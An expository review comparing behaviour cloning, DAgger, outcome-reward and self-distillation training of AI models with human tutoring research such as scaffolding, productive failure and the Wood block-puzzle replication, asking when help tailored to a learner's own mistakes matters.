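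DART first trains the robot on some demonstrations. It then measures how the robot's actions differ from the expert's, and sets the size and direction of the disturbances to imitate those errors. The expert gives more demonstrations with these disturbances, and the robot retrains on all the demonstrations.

In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger. In the most complex task, which used a simulated human body, the disturbances lowered the expert's score by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran during training scored over 80% below the expert. Such failures could damage a real robot. In a physical test, four people taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard to reach a bottle of mustard. The robot succeeded 79% of the time with DART and 49% with ordinary demonstrations. Stronger disturbances lowered the success rate to 72%, perhaps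 because they made demonstrating too difficult.

DART is only partly a case of learning from someone else's mistakes. The expert never sees the learner's attempts, but the disturbances are modelled on the learner's errors, and Laskey and colleagues got poor results with disturbances that weren't modelled on them. A struggling student in a recorded tutorial can play a similar role to the disturbances. Lee and colleagues mention a study in which observers learned more from videos of "strugglers" than from those of "sailers", who found the task easy, although the observers preferred watching the sailers.

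### Steering is harder to copy than subtraction

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the learner matching the expert exactly for whole tasks. A learner can do this in subtraction, where there are only a few marks to choose from, but not with a steering wheel, which can turn to any angle. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.17 degrees, the learner will be slightly off, so it departs from the expert at the first step.

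Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that in some systems a clone's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is much worse than T²ε. For example, an error of a thousandth of a degree that grows by 10% per step is about a tenth of a degree after 50 steps and nearly 14 degrees after 100.

This can happen even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues imagine two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's way of steering keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the learner to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. A learner that imitates well therefore risks destabilising its system. In a simulation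 of such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

The proof for stable systems applies to learners with smooth, simple policies. For unstable systems, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can, in general, avoid exponentially growing errors. This is the strongest result against relying on records, at least for physical skills. It doesn't cover text, where a model chooses from a fixed vocabulary, and in 2026 researchers found that well-tuned off-policy distillation can match on-policy distillation. Rounding physical actions to a fixed set doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding errors can build up without limit unless the system is stable enough, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026).

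Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found two ways around the problem that still don't need a live expert. In stable systems, the learner can commit to several actions at once without checking the results in between, which gives the effects of an error time to fade before the learner reacts to them. In other systems, the expert can demonstrate under random disturbances, provided the expert can recover from them. Zhang and colleagues showed that these disturbances push the expert in exactly the directions where the learner's errors would otherwise grow.

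Zhang and colleagues conclude that asking an expert repeated questions is unnecessary in theory. Their disturbances, which were not modelled on the learner's errors, worked more reliably than DART or DAgger in a test with a simulated human body. But Laskey and colleagues found that such disturbances did badly, so the right kind may depend on details of the task and its set-up. With either kind, the expert has to produce a different record, one that includes recoveries.

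### When a live expert is still worth having

Recent theory gives several conditions under which live correction does better than cloning, one of which concerns the cost of the expert's time. Foster and colleagues count complete demonstrations, but a live expert can comment on just part of a task. In Li and Zhang's *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024), the learner performs a task and asks the expert about one randomly chosen step. Li and Zhang proved that this is more cost-effective than cloning if a live answer costs much less than R/u times as much as one recorded step, where R is the largest total penalty for a task and u is the most that one wrong move can add to it. If R is 100 and u is 1, live answers are worth having even if they cost ten times as much as recorded steps. On several simulated robot tasks, their learner did as well as a clone or better with half as many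 expert answers. The advantage disappears when mistakes are hard to recover from, because u is then close to R.

Live correction can also help a learner that is simpler than the expert. An expert at subtraction might borrow for some sums and count up for others, out of habits the pupil can't work out. But the pupil only needs to know which steps lead to a right answer. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner who can represent how good each action is, but not which one the expert would choose, can still match the expert's results by asking questions during its own attempts. Demonstrations alone are not enough in general. On simulated control tasks, the paper's method had the largest advantage over both cloning and DAgger when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

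The expert may also make mistakes. If an expert goes wrong at 5% of steps, fewer than one in 100 demonstrations of a 100-step task will be free of errors, and each error can take the rest of the demonstration off course. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that the number of demonstrations needed to do as well as an error-free expert can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner performs the task and the same unreliable expert comments on each step, the number of attempts needed grows much more slowly, because a wrong comment doesn't change what happens next. Their main results assume that the learner knows how often and in what way the expert errs, but some extend to cases where the learner doesn't know this. In their tests with unreliable experts on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, on-policy training did better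 than cloning.

### What the records must contain

Other people's lessons are enough only if the learner makes few mistakes or the records of those lessons cover the kinds of mistakes it makes and the situations it gets into. A learner makes few mistakes when it is capable of doing exactly what the expert does and has enough good demonstrations.

More of the same demonstrations may not provide that coverage. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports a direct test with a robot that retrieves objects from clutter. After training on 26,373 expert answers from attempts that the expert controlled, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time. With the same number of answers about situations from the robot's own attempts, it succeeded 87.8% of the time. With 111,555 answers from the expert's attempts, more than four times as many, it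 succeeded only 78.8% of the time.

How well other pupils' lessons cover a pupil's mistakes depends on how closely those mistakes resemble earlier pupils' mistakes, as Lee and colleagues expect. Subtraction is a promising case, because a school could record a lesson for each common bug in Brown and VanLehn's catalogue. Someone or something would still have to notice which bug a pupil has that day and choose the right recording.

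## The case that one's own attempts matter more than tailored help

According to the third position, much of the work of matching help to a pupil's error is unnecessary. Once pupils have made their own attempts and mistakes, the same lesson for everyone may be enough.

### Attempt first, lesson second

In *Productive Failure*, Kapur and Roll (2023) describe a way of teaching that follows this order. Students first work on a problem that needs a concept they haven't been taught, without hints or corrections from the teacher. They usually fail. The teacher then teaches the concept.

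In one study, 133 ninth-graders in Singapore learned about standard deviation. Some began by working in groups with a table of the goals three football strikers scored over 20 years, and had to invent a formula to show which striker was most consistent. The strikers had the same average and range, so students had to look at how the goals were spread. In 40 minutes, each group produced about six solutions, none of which worked properly. The teacher compared these solutions with one another and then worked through the standard one. In other classes, the same teacher explained standard deviation first and set the strikers problem afterwards.

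On a test the next day, the students who had failed first were better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at solving problems on a related concept they hadn't been taught. They were no better at calculating a standard deviation. Kapur and Roll think students learn from a failed attempt what a solution has to do. For instance, a student who adds up a striker's ups and downs might notice that a longer career gives a bigger total, and see why the formula divides by the number of years.

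A review of 166 such comparisons found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations in understanding and transfer, and 0.58 when teachers followed the design closely. The advantage was smaller for younger children, and there was none for carrying out procedures. Productive failure may therefore do little for a child learning to borrow in 52 − 38.

The lesson in productive failure is not completely standard either, because the teacher discusses solutions that the class produced. *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test* (Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar arrangement with 175 eighth-graders preparing for New York's state algebra examination. For half of the material, teachers taught eight ordinary sessions. For the other half, pupils took four short tests, and after each one the teacher held a session on the class's errors. Scores rose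 by 12.7 percentage points with ordinary teaching and by 10.6 with the tests and error sessions. The difference was not statistically significant, and the second method used half as much teaching time.

Choosing the right errors to discuss was not enough to make those sessions work. Of the two teachers who kept most closely to their classes' common errors, one had the best results with this method and the other had the worst. Pupils learned more when teachers discussed with them why an answer was wrong than when teachers steered them to the correct answer.

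### Why a wrong answer might help

In many experiments, people who guessed wrongly and then saw the correct answer remembered it better than people who had only read it. Psychologists once expected the opposite, because producing a wrong answer should strengthen it in memory and make it compete with the right one.

In *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, Metcalfe and Xu (2017) explain this by reconsolidation, a theory that grew out of research on fear memories in rats. According to the theory, retrieving a memory makes it unstable for a short time. If the retrieved answer was right, the memory settles again and becomes stronger, but if the answer was wrong, the correct one can change the memory while it is unstable.

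Only a person who retrieves an answer should get this benefit, so it shouldn't help a pupil who only hears a classmate's mistake, or one who is asked a question and can't think of an answer. Metcalfe and Xu's results fit both predictions. People remembered more after answering than after listening to someone else answer, and being asked didn't help those who gave no answer.

The evidence for reconsolidation is weaker. Stemerding and colleagues repeated a human experiment on it in 2022 and did not find the effect, according to FORRT's *Prediction error demarcates the transition from retrieval, to reconsolidation, to new learning*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. *The Pretesting Effect* (Mera, Dianova and Marin-Garcia, 2025) found that guessing first still helped when the correct answer came one or two days later, though immediate answers worked better. A short period of instability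 does not easily explain the benefit after a delay, unless seeing the answer brought the old guess back to mind. *Learning from mistakes* supports a rival account, in which larger errors lead to larger changes in memory. The third position could rest on either account, since both begin with the learner's own answer.

Some of the benefit may also come from spending longer on each question. *Errorful learning of trivia questions and answers* points out that in one early experiment, everyone had 8 seconds to study each question with its answer, but the guessers had another 12 seconds beforehand.

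### 125 hours of physics tutoring

In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003) looked for the moments in live tutoring when students learn. Forty-two students at the University of Pittsburgh each spent three or four hours solving five mechanics problems with one of two experienced tutors. Student and tutor sat in different rooms and talked by phone while the tutor watched a copy of the student's screen, so they could not exchange gestures or glances that the recordings would miss.

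The students took the same test before and after the tutoring. Its questions checked separate principles, such as the principle that an object slowing down accelerates in the direction opposite to its motion. Students counted as gaining a principle if they used it after the tutoring but not before.

VanLehn and colleagues divided the dialogues into episodes, each about one principle, and coded how each episode began. Sometimes the tutor applied the principle before the student could try. Sometimes the student reached an impasse, which here meant making an error, getting stuck, or doing the right thing while expressing doubt. In the remaining episodes the student applied the principle correctly and without hesitation. The coders also recorded what the tutor explained, for example whether the tutor stated the principle in general terms or said why an error was wrong.

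A first analysis, of eight students, found little except that shorter discussions went with more learning, perhaps because easy principles need less discussion. VanLehn and colleagues then examined five principles across all 42 students. They set one aside because the test question turned out to need a version of it that the tutors hadn't taught. For the other four, the results were:

| How the principle was first applied | Cases | Student gained the principle |
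|---|---|---|
| Student reached an impasse | 62 | 33 (53%) |
| Tutor applied it | 14 | 3 (21%) |
| Student applied it correctly without doubt | 19 | 2 (11%) |

(Elsewhere the paper splits the 33 cases without an impasse into 11 and 22.)

The tutors' explanations mattered less. For example, 16 students reached an impasse over the principle that a knot in a string can be treated as an object with forces acting on it. Thirteen of them gained the principle, and none of the four kinds of explanation that the coders looked for made a reliable difference.

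Explanations did seem to matter for two other principles. Students were more likely to learn about deceleration if the tutor stated the rule in general terms, probably because the tutoring problem was about a descending elevator and the test problem was about a truck. Four of six students learned an equation for distance travelled when the tutor explained why their own version was wrong, compared with one of seven when the tutor only corrected it. None of the eight students who were shown a mathematical derivation of the equation learned it. VanLehn and colleagues suggest that a tutor's explanations may work mainly by making students think harder about what they already know.

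One badly worded problem accounts for much of the gap between cases with and without an impasse. It asked for the acceleration of "the two-block system", which revealed that the two blocks should count as one object. Sixteen students got this right without hesitation, and none of them gained the principle. If we leave that principle out, students still gained more often with an impasse (27 of 53 cases) than without one (5 of 17), but this difference rests on few cases.

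The tutors also pointed out every error that a student didn't notice, so even students who heard little explanation got immediate feedback on their own work. We can't tell from the study whether a standard lesson would have done as well. VanLehn and colleagues advise tutors to let students reach an impasse, ask them to explain the right step, and explain it only if the students can't. This advice is itself contingent, because the amount of help depends on whether the student fails.

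### Learning from the result alone

Some machine learning methods leave out the lesson altogether. In reinforcement learning from outcome rewards, a model attempts problems and a program checks its final answers. Nobody shows it a correct solution or corrects a step. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, describe the standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

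1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem.
2. The checker gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each result and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the resulting score is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 52 − 38 and two of them reach 14. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. An attempt that borrows correctly in the units column but ends in 24 gets −0.58 for every step, including the correct ones. The algorithm can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts.

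### Checking one's own work against the answer

On-policy self-distillation gives a model feedback on each step of its own attempt. The model first acts as the student, writing an attempt when given only the problem. The same model then acts as the teacher. It is also given a reference answer, and it assigns a probability to each possible next step at every point in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A pupil does something similar by going back over a sum with the answer from the back of the book.

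Suppose an attempt has reached the tens column and the 5 is still a 5. The student might give a probability of 70% to taking 3 from 5 and 30% to going back to change the 5 to a 4. With the answer 14 in view, the same model might give 20% and 80%. Liu and colleagues measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over all possible next steps, where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. Here it is

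0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.58.

The gap is zero wherever seeing the answer makes no difference, so training concentrates on the steps where it does.

The reference answer is the same whatever mistake the model makes, just as a standard lesson is the same for every pupil. The model uses this answer to correct its own attempt, work a tutor would otherwise do.

This can go wrong if the model uses the answer poorly. Liu and colleagues warn that self-distillation alone can reinforce steps that look plausible but belong to an attempt that fails overall. They therefore combine it with outcome rewards and apply it only to attempts that score above their group's average. They found that the combination did better than either GRPO or self-distillation alone.

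### Whose situations and whose answers

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these training methods with one scheme. Each method collects situations, pairs them with answers, and gives each pair a weight. A positive weight makes the answer more likely in that situation, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Method | Whose situations? | Whose answers? | Weight of each example |
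|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher's | Teacher's | All equal |
| Outcome rewards | Learner's | Learner's | How much better the result was than expected |
| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Learner's | How much more likely the teacher was than the learner to give that answer |
| DAgger | A mixture, with more of the learner's over time | Teacher's | All equal |
| AggreVaTe, as adapted by Li and colleagues | Learner's at first, then the teacher's | Teacher's | All equal |

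Li and colleagues do not discuss human teaching, but the three positions fit their scheme fairly well. Behaviour cloning corresponds to the view that other people's lessons are enough, and DAgger to the view that correction must start from the learner's own mistakes.

The third position is closest to outcome rewards, where the situations and answers are the learner's own and only the weights come from outside. On-policy distillation also uses the learner's own situations and answers, but it is nearer to tutoring because it needs a teacher to judge each of the learner's steps. Self-distillation replaces that teacher with the learner and a reference answer, so it belongs with the third position.

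The scheme has no column for whether the amount of help changes after a failure, so a tutor who followed the contingent shift rule and one who always demonstrated the next step would both be in DAgger's row.

### When the learner never succeeds

A model learns nothing from outcome rewards on a problem it never solves. If it makes eight attempts and all fail, each attempt's reward equals the group's average, so each scores zero. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and at a success rate of 0.1% the chance is below 1%. In Li and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised two small models' scores on a standard test of software repair by half a point at most, though it used fewer training tasks than the other methods.

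People have a similar difficulty when they get no help after an attempt. Metcalfe and colleagues cite a review which found that learners who had to discover things without feedback had limited success, but those who discovered things with guidance did better than those given explicit instruction. Human learners can benefit from a wrong answer if they hear the right one afterwards, but GRPO never gives the model the right answer.

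One reply is to choose problems that the learner can sometimes solve. Li and colleagues drew their GRPO tasks from a moderately difficult set, so that groups of attempts would contain both successes and failures. Kapur and Roll similarly recommend problems on which students can make gradual progress. But a problem's difficulty depends on who attempts it, so somebody still has to fit the problems to the learner, as Wood's group did in DATA.

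Another reply is to add feedback on individual steps. Self-distillation can in principle correct a failed attempt, but Liu and colleagues' safeguard turns it off for attempts that are no better than their group's average. So when every attempt in a group fails, the model gets no help from the reference answer either.

A teacher can also take part in the early attempts. In Li and colleagues' version of DAgger, the teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the third. They argue that on-policy distillation needs this kind of help too, because a weak student's first attempts often fail so early that the teacher has little worth correcting. This help gets beginners started, but it gives up the third position for them, and they are the learners Wood thought needed contingent help most.

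## Does fitting help to the learner improve human learning?

### Four ways to teach a block puzzle

The study of mothers teaching the pyramid could not show whether following the contingent shift rule caused children to learn more. An experiment can, because the experimenters decide how to teach each child. In 1978 Wood and colleagues had one tutor teach 32 preschool children to put together a difficult wooden block puzzle. The tutor taught four groups of eight, using a different method with each group, and each child then tried the puzzle alone.

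The methods differed in the kind of help the tutor gave. Suppose a child has just joined the wrong two blocks:

| Method | What the tutor might do next |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Puts the right pair together while the child watches |
| Verbal instruction | Describes the blocks to look for, without touching them |
| Swing | Gives either a vague hint or a full demonstration, with nothing in between |
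| Contingent | Gives slightly more direct help than last time, such as pointing to the right blocks if a spoken hint has just failed |

The contingent group did far better than the others. A project description on Utrecht University's *Dr. Nienke Smit* page calls the effect "huge", a label statisticians use for differences of about two standard deviations or more. It also says the estimate was very imprecise because each group had only eight children.

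The idea spread widely anyway. By 2019 the Dutch education inspectorate was checking every year how well teachers adapted their instruction to their students, though nobody had yet closely repeated the experiment.

### The replication

Nienke Smit, an education researcher at Utrecht, and three colleagues tested the same four methods with 285 three-year-olds, randomly assigning about 71 to each. *What it takes to tutor* describes the result. The team registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data. Hendrick writes in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding* that several trained tutors taught the children at 26 locations, and that the people who scored the recordings did not know what the team expected of each child's group.

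Contingent teaching had no effect on how well the children did the puzzle alone. Hendrick reports no significant difference between the four methods in how much of the puzzle the children completed, how efficiently they worked or how independent they were. Because a study can miss a difference if it is too small, the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. These strongly favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

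Careless tutoring doesn't explain the change. Tutors followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978, and the teaching took about as long as it did then. Contingent teaching might have done better if tutors had followed the rule perfectly, but the original tutor got a very large effect without following it perfectly.

A live tutor sat with the children in all four groups, so the experiment tested one way of choosing how much help to give. It did not test whether a child would have done as well with a recording.

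### Why the effect may have disappeared

Chance is the simplest explanation. Suppose children's scores on a puzzle have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a tutor taught two groups of eight the same way, their averages would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, and by more than 10 points about one time in 20. With 71 children in each group, a difference of more than about 3 points would be equally rare.

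Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With groups of eight, a difference has to be nearly 11 points to be statistically significant. If contingent teaching really added 3 points, an experiment of this size could detect the effect only when chance made the measured difference more than three times too large.

Still, something besides luck probably contributed to the huge effect. On the same scale, a huge effect is a difference of at least 20 points, and two groups of eight taught identically would differ by that much less than once in 500 tries.

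Hendrick writes that the demonstration, verbal and swing groups did about as well in the replication as in the 1978 experiment. Only the contingent groups differed, and the eight children in the 1978 contingent group had tried the task far more often than children in the replication did. Hendrick suggests that these eight may have been more motivated or confident, but the tutor may also have encouraged them to try more. One tutor taught all 32 children in the original experiment and may have been better at contingent teaching than at the other methods, or more enthusiastic about it. The replication used several tutors, so its result depends less on any one person's talents.

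Smit hypothesizes that contingent help works only if the tutor and child keep attending to the same thing. Smit told Hendrick that the older three-year-olds did much better than the younger ones, that language ability varied widely, and that many children lost attention. Smit is now measuring joint attention between teachers and students and testing whether training teachers to increase it improves learning.

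The children's age and attention could explain why the rule failed in the replication, but they explain less well why the two experiments disagree. If the new children were generally less attentive or less able, they should have done worse with all four methods, but they did worse only with contingent teaching. Attention could explain this if contingent teaching depends on it much more than the other methods do. That is possible, since a hint is of little use to a child who has stopped looking at the blocks. When Smit wrote to Wood about the results, Wood replied that the ecology of infants has changed a lot, but still thought that preschoolers should be able to learn the task.

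Another objection is that the rule is too crude, because it places every kind of help on a single scale from less control to more. A tutor who dictates each move in words may leave a child less freedom than one who silently points to a block. To apply the rule, the tutor must also decide what counts as a failure. Some children in the replication were shy and slow to start, and a tutor could read their hesitation as thinking or as being stuck. Others asked for more help right after getting some because they wanted to finish quickly, while the tutor was trying to make them independent.

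Wood came to share some of these doubts. Hendrick quotes a later remark by Wood on when to intervene: "I used to think this was a relatively straightforward issue, but not anymore". However, the 1978 tutor used the same crude rule. If the rule's crudeness explains why contingent teaching has no advantage, the original advantage must have come from something else.

In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, Smit says that scaffolding works less well than people believed, though not that it is useless, and that researchers have to ask again what tailored help is and when to give it. This seems fair. The replication is strong evidence against one precise rule for young children and one task, but it leaves open whether a skilled tutor can do better by using more information than the child's last success or failure.

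### Older learners and whole classrooms

According to Utrecht University's project description, two looser replications of the 1978 experiment, Murphy and Messer (2000) and Pratt and Savoy-Levine (1998), did find a benefit with older children and problems in mathematics and science, but their estimates were also very imprecise. Pratt and Savoy-Levine compared tutors who used all or several levels of help with tutors who gave only highly directive help. Children with the more flexible tutors also felt less negative about the session. But always giving highly directive help is a poor way to tutor, so the flexible tutors' advantage might show only that children should have something left to do.

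A classroom teacher has to divide help among many students. An experiment on this involved 30 Dutch social studies teachers and 768 students aged 12 to 15, who worked in groups of about four on a project about the European Union. Seventeen teachers had a two-hour session on scaffolding and then reviewed videos of their own lessons with a researcher. They learned to find out what a group understood before helping it, and then to follow the contingent shift rule.

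The training raised the share of the trained teachers' responses that followed the rule from about 50% to about 80%, while the untrained teachers' share stayed between 30% and 40%. But finding out what students understand takes time, so each group waited longer for help. By the end, groups in the trained teachers' classes worked alone for about 10 minutes between visits, up from 5. Groups in the other classes worked alone for just under 4 minutes.

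The training had changed both the teachers' contingency and the time between their visits, so the researchers dropped the simple comparison between trained and untrained teachers. Instead, they examined how each class's results varied with each factor. Classes with more contingent teachers did not improve more on a multiple-choice test or on a written task about how European institutions differ.

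After the researchers adjusted for how hard students said they had worked, students gained more on the multiple-choice test from less contingent help if teachers visited often, and from more contingent help if visits were rare. A group left alone for 10 minutes may well need its next piece of help to fit. But the pattern appeared on only one of the two tests, and only after an adjustment that is hard to interpret, because good help may itself make students work harder. The measure of contingency was also rough, because it came from two conversations per teacher at the start of the project and two at the end, and every student in a class got the same score.

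Students with more contingent teachers did like the help more, regardless of how often the teacher came round. The effect was small, but a teacher might care about it even if test scores don't change.

### What the help is about

The contingent shift rule concerns how much help to give. A tutor also has to decide what the help should be about, and this may matter more. In *Exploring the Nature of Effective Scaffolding*, Rodgers and D'Agostino compared these two decisions in lessons for children having trouble learning to read. The teachers were training in Reading Recovery, a one-to-one tutoring programme.

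Rodgers and D'Agostino ranked 38 teachers by how much their students' reading improved over a year, adjusting for the children's starting level and for differences such as whether they were still learning English. They then analysed two videos, recorded 10 weeks apart, of each of the top four and bottom six teachers. For every exchange, they noted whether the teacher had followed the contingent shift rule.

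The two groups of teachers followed the rule about equally often, in 62% of exchanges for the more successful group and 64% for the less successful one. Both followed it less over time, and the rate fell from 84% to 56%, even though they were training to be contingent.

The two groups of teachers differed in what their prompts were about. The programme teaches that a beginner can work out a word from its letters, the meaning of the story and what would sound right in speech. A child who gets stuck is often using some of these clues and neglecting another. Teachers in the more successful group were eight times as likely to draw attention to the neglected clue.

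For example, a child in one of the videos is stuck on the word "truck". The teacher asks what it is, and the child says "milk". The teacher then points out the "tr" sound, because "milk" may have made sense in the story but doesn't fit the letters. A teacher who gave the same amount of help by talking about the story would have missed the problem.

Wood describes something similar between two six-year-olds playing shop. A boy counted a 10-pence coin as one and decided they could not afford an 18-pence eraser. The girl with him picked up the coin, told him "This is 10" and counted on from there. The next day the boy could do such sums alone. Wood had deliberately chosen children who were about to discover counting on, so the boy may have needed very little help. But the girl's help addressed exactly what he had overlooked. Wood suspects that much everyday tutoring works by drawing attention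 in this way, but admits having no real evidence for it.

Rodgers and D'Agostino's result is a correlation from 10 teachers at the two ends of a ranking, and comparing extremes tends to make differences look larger. Teachers who notice what a child is neglecting are probably better in other ways too. Still, both measures came from the same videos, and only one distinguished the more successful teachers.

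This kind of fit also has a closer parallel in machine learning than the contingent shift rule does. The teacher who answers "milk" with "tr" is responding to the situation this learner has reached, as the expert in DAgger does.

### Tutoring against reading the same material

Conversation with a tutor might help even if the tutor follows no particular rule. *When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a student who asks why the heart goes "lub dub". The tutor could explain that the heart has two strong chambers and two weaker ones. If the tutor instead asks how many chambers the heart has, the student might ask what a chamber is. The tutor then learns that the explanation would have made little sense to this student.

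To test whether such exchanges improve learning, experimenters have to give other students the same content without the conversation. Otherwise tutored students might do better only because the tutor told them more. VanLehn and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen comparisons, only some of which controlled the content closely. The results depended mostly on what the untutored students were doing, as in these five:

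| Subject | What the comparison students did | Did students in tutorial dialogue learn more? |
|---|---|---|
| How lenses work | Listened to a lecture | Yes |
| Heart and circulation | Read a textbook written by the tutors | Yes |
| Heart and circulation | Made predictions and read a printed explanation when one was wrong | No |
| Physics | Wrote answers to questions and then read model answers | No |
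| Physics | Read ten short lessons and wrote a summary of each | No |

Tutored students usually learned more than students who only read or listened, but usually no more than students who also answered questions or solved problems. One exception was a computer course in which students who only watched a lecture learned as much as those who worked with a computer tutor. When the lecturer added probing questions, the students watching learned more than the tutored students, although the questions may have added content.

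The studies of heart and circulation are especially useful because they come from the same research programme. Students had to predict how a medical event would affect measures such as heart rate. Expert tutoring produced better predictions than a textbook did. But when all the students practised making predictions on a computer and got help with their own mistakes, a typed dialogue about each mistake worked no better than a printed explanation.

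In the physics study with model answers, the comparison students each wrote a paragraph and then all read the same correct paragraph, whatever they had written. They learned as much as students who discussed their answers with an expert tutor. This is consistent with the view that an attempt followed by a standard lesson can be enough.

These null results have limits. One study, on electricity, had only 20 students, and its result leaned towards the more interactive tutoring. VanLehn and colleagues also warn that able students often learn equally well from many kinds of teaching, while weaker ones may need more support. An experiment that mixes able and weaker students could therefore miss a benefit to the weaker ones. The block puzzle replication is harder to explain this way, since the children were very young and the puzzle was difficult for all of them.

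### Teaching from the class's own errors

The algebra study by Metcalfe and colleagues is the closest classroom counterpart to on-policy correction and resembles one round of DAgger. For half of the material, the teachers replaced ordinary lessons with short tests and sessions on the class's errors. The test questions came from past exams. A computer ranked the errors by frequency, and the teacher discussed them the next day.

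But the teacher had time to discuss only some of the errors, and usually chose the common ones. Suppose most of a class wrote 24 for 52 − 38 because they borrowed without reducing the tens digit, and one student wrote 26 because he hadn't borrowed at all. The lesson would probably be about reducing the tens digit, so that student would see other students' mistake corrected instead of his own.

Over two years, four teachers each taught half of the material one way and half the other way. They swapped the halves in the second year so that neither method always had the easier half.

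The students' total gains did not reliably differ between the two methods, so Metcalfe and colleagues also divided the gains by the hours teachers had spent teaching. Students gained 3.48 percentage points per hour from the sessions on errors and 2.09 from ordinary lessons, a reliable difference.

This rate leaves out the time students spent taking the tests. If we count that time, each method took six hours (eight 45-minute sessions), and students gained about 1.8 points per hour with the tests and 2.1 with ordinary lessons. So the method saved teachers' time but not students'. A school that is short of teachers might find this useful, since somebody less qualified can supervise a test.

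The tests may also have helped directly, because answering questions improves memory and these questions came from earlier versions of the same examination. No group took the tests and then had lessons unrelated to its errors, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussing the errors.

Metcalfe and colleagues came closer to answering this in a further analysis, which compared the questions each student had got wrong with the questions the teacher went on to discuss. The match was better for some students than for others. If help with one's own errors is what counts, students with a better match should have gained more, but they did not. However, the match varied only within a limited range, because all four teachers chose questions that many students had got wrong. Metcalfe and colleagues say they cannot tell what would have happened if teachers had spent the time on questions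 that everyone had answered correctly.

The four teachers were about equally effective per hour in ordinary lessons, but their results varied a lot in the sessions on errors. Two did clearly better in these sessions than in ordinary lessons, one did slightly better and one did no better.

The difference may lie in how much the teachers discussed the reasons for errors with the class. Students whose teachers did this more had larger gains, while those whose teachers spent longer lecturing about their errors had smaller gains. Time spent working towards the right answer together made no difference.

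The two teachers who led the most discussions may simply have been better teachers. Metcalfe and colleagues make a good argument against this, that the two had no advantage in ordinary lessons, but their analysis was exploratory and involved only four teachers, none of whom had been told which style to use. A teacher who discusses errors also hears students' reasoning and can respond to it, so these sessions may have contained much more contingent help than the lectures did.

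### Responses that depend on the learner

None of these comparisons keeps a tutor's words the same and changes only whether those words are a response to the learner. A yoked control does this, and developmental psychologists have used it with very young children.

Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social Feedback to Infants' Babbling Facilitates Rapid Phonological Learning*, studied infants aged about nine and a half months. They asked some mothers to speak to their babies immediately after the babies babbled. Other mothers spoke at times copied from a mother in the first group, so their babies heard similar speech at moments unrelated to their own babbling. The babies in the first group soon began to use the sound patterns in their mothers' speech, such as a consonant followed by a vowel, but the babies in the second group did not.

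In *Skype Me!*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) ran a similar test with 36 toddlers. An experimenter taught them new verbs in person, over video chat, or in a recording of a video chat with another child. Toddlers learned the verbs in person and over live video but not from the recording, so the screen itself did not prevent learning.

The recording in this experiment closely resembles the recorded lesson in the subtraction example, and it failed completely. But toddlers may have an extra difficulty with recordings. If a person on a screen asks a question and then ignores the answer, a two-year-old may stop treating that person as someone to learn from. University students know that a lecturer in a video cannot hear them, and can still learn from the lecture.

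Both experiments were about timely responses to what a child had just done. Neither involved correcting a mistake, since babbling isn't wrong and the toddlers were learning new words. The results are good evidence that such responses can matter in themselves, at least for children just beginning to speak.

### Which parts of contingency hold up

The contingent shift rule has the weakest support. It made no difference in the only large experiment that tested it directly, which used a puzzle chosen to be too hard for children to manage alone. Wood's theory predicts the greatest benefit on such tasks. The studies in its favour were small, and some compared it with lecturing or with constant directive help. Tutors may still have good reasons to give less help after a success, such as leaving the learner more to do, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on the rule to improve learning.

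There is much better evidence for having learners act for themselves than for fitting help to them. Learners who answered questions or solved problems gained most of tutoring's advantage over reading, even when they then got a standard explanation instead of one fitted to them.

How soon help must come seems to depend on the learner. A baby is unlikely to connect its mother's words with a sound it made a minute earlier, but an eighth-grader can discuss yesterday's mistake because they can still look at the test paper.

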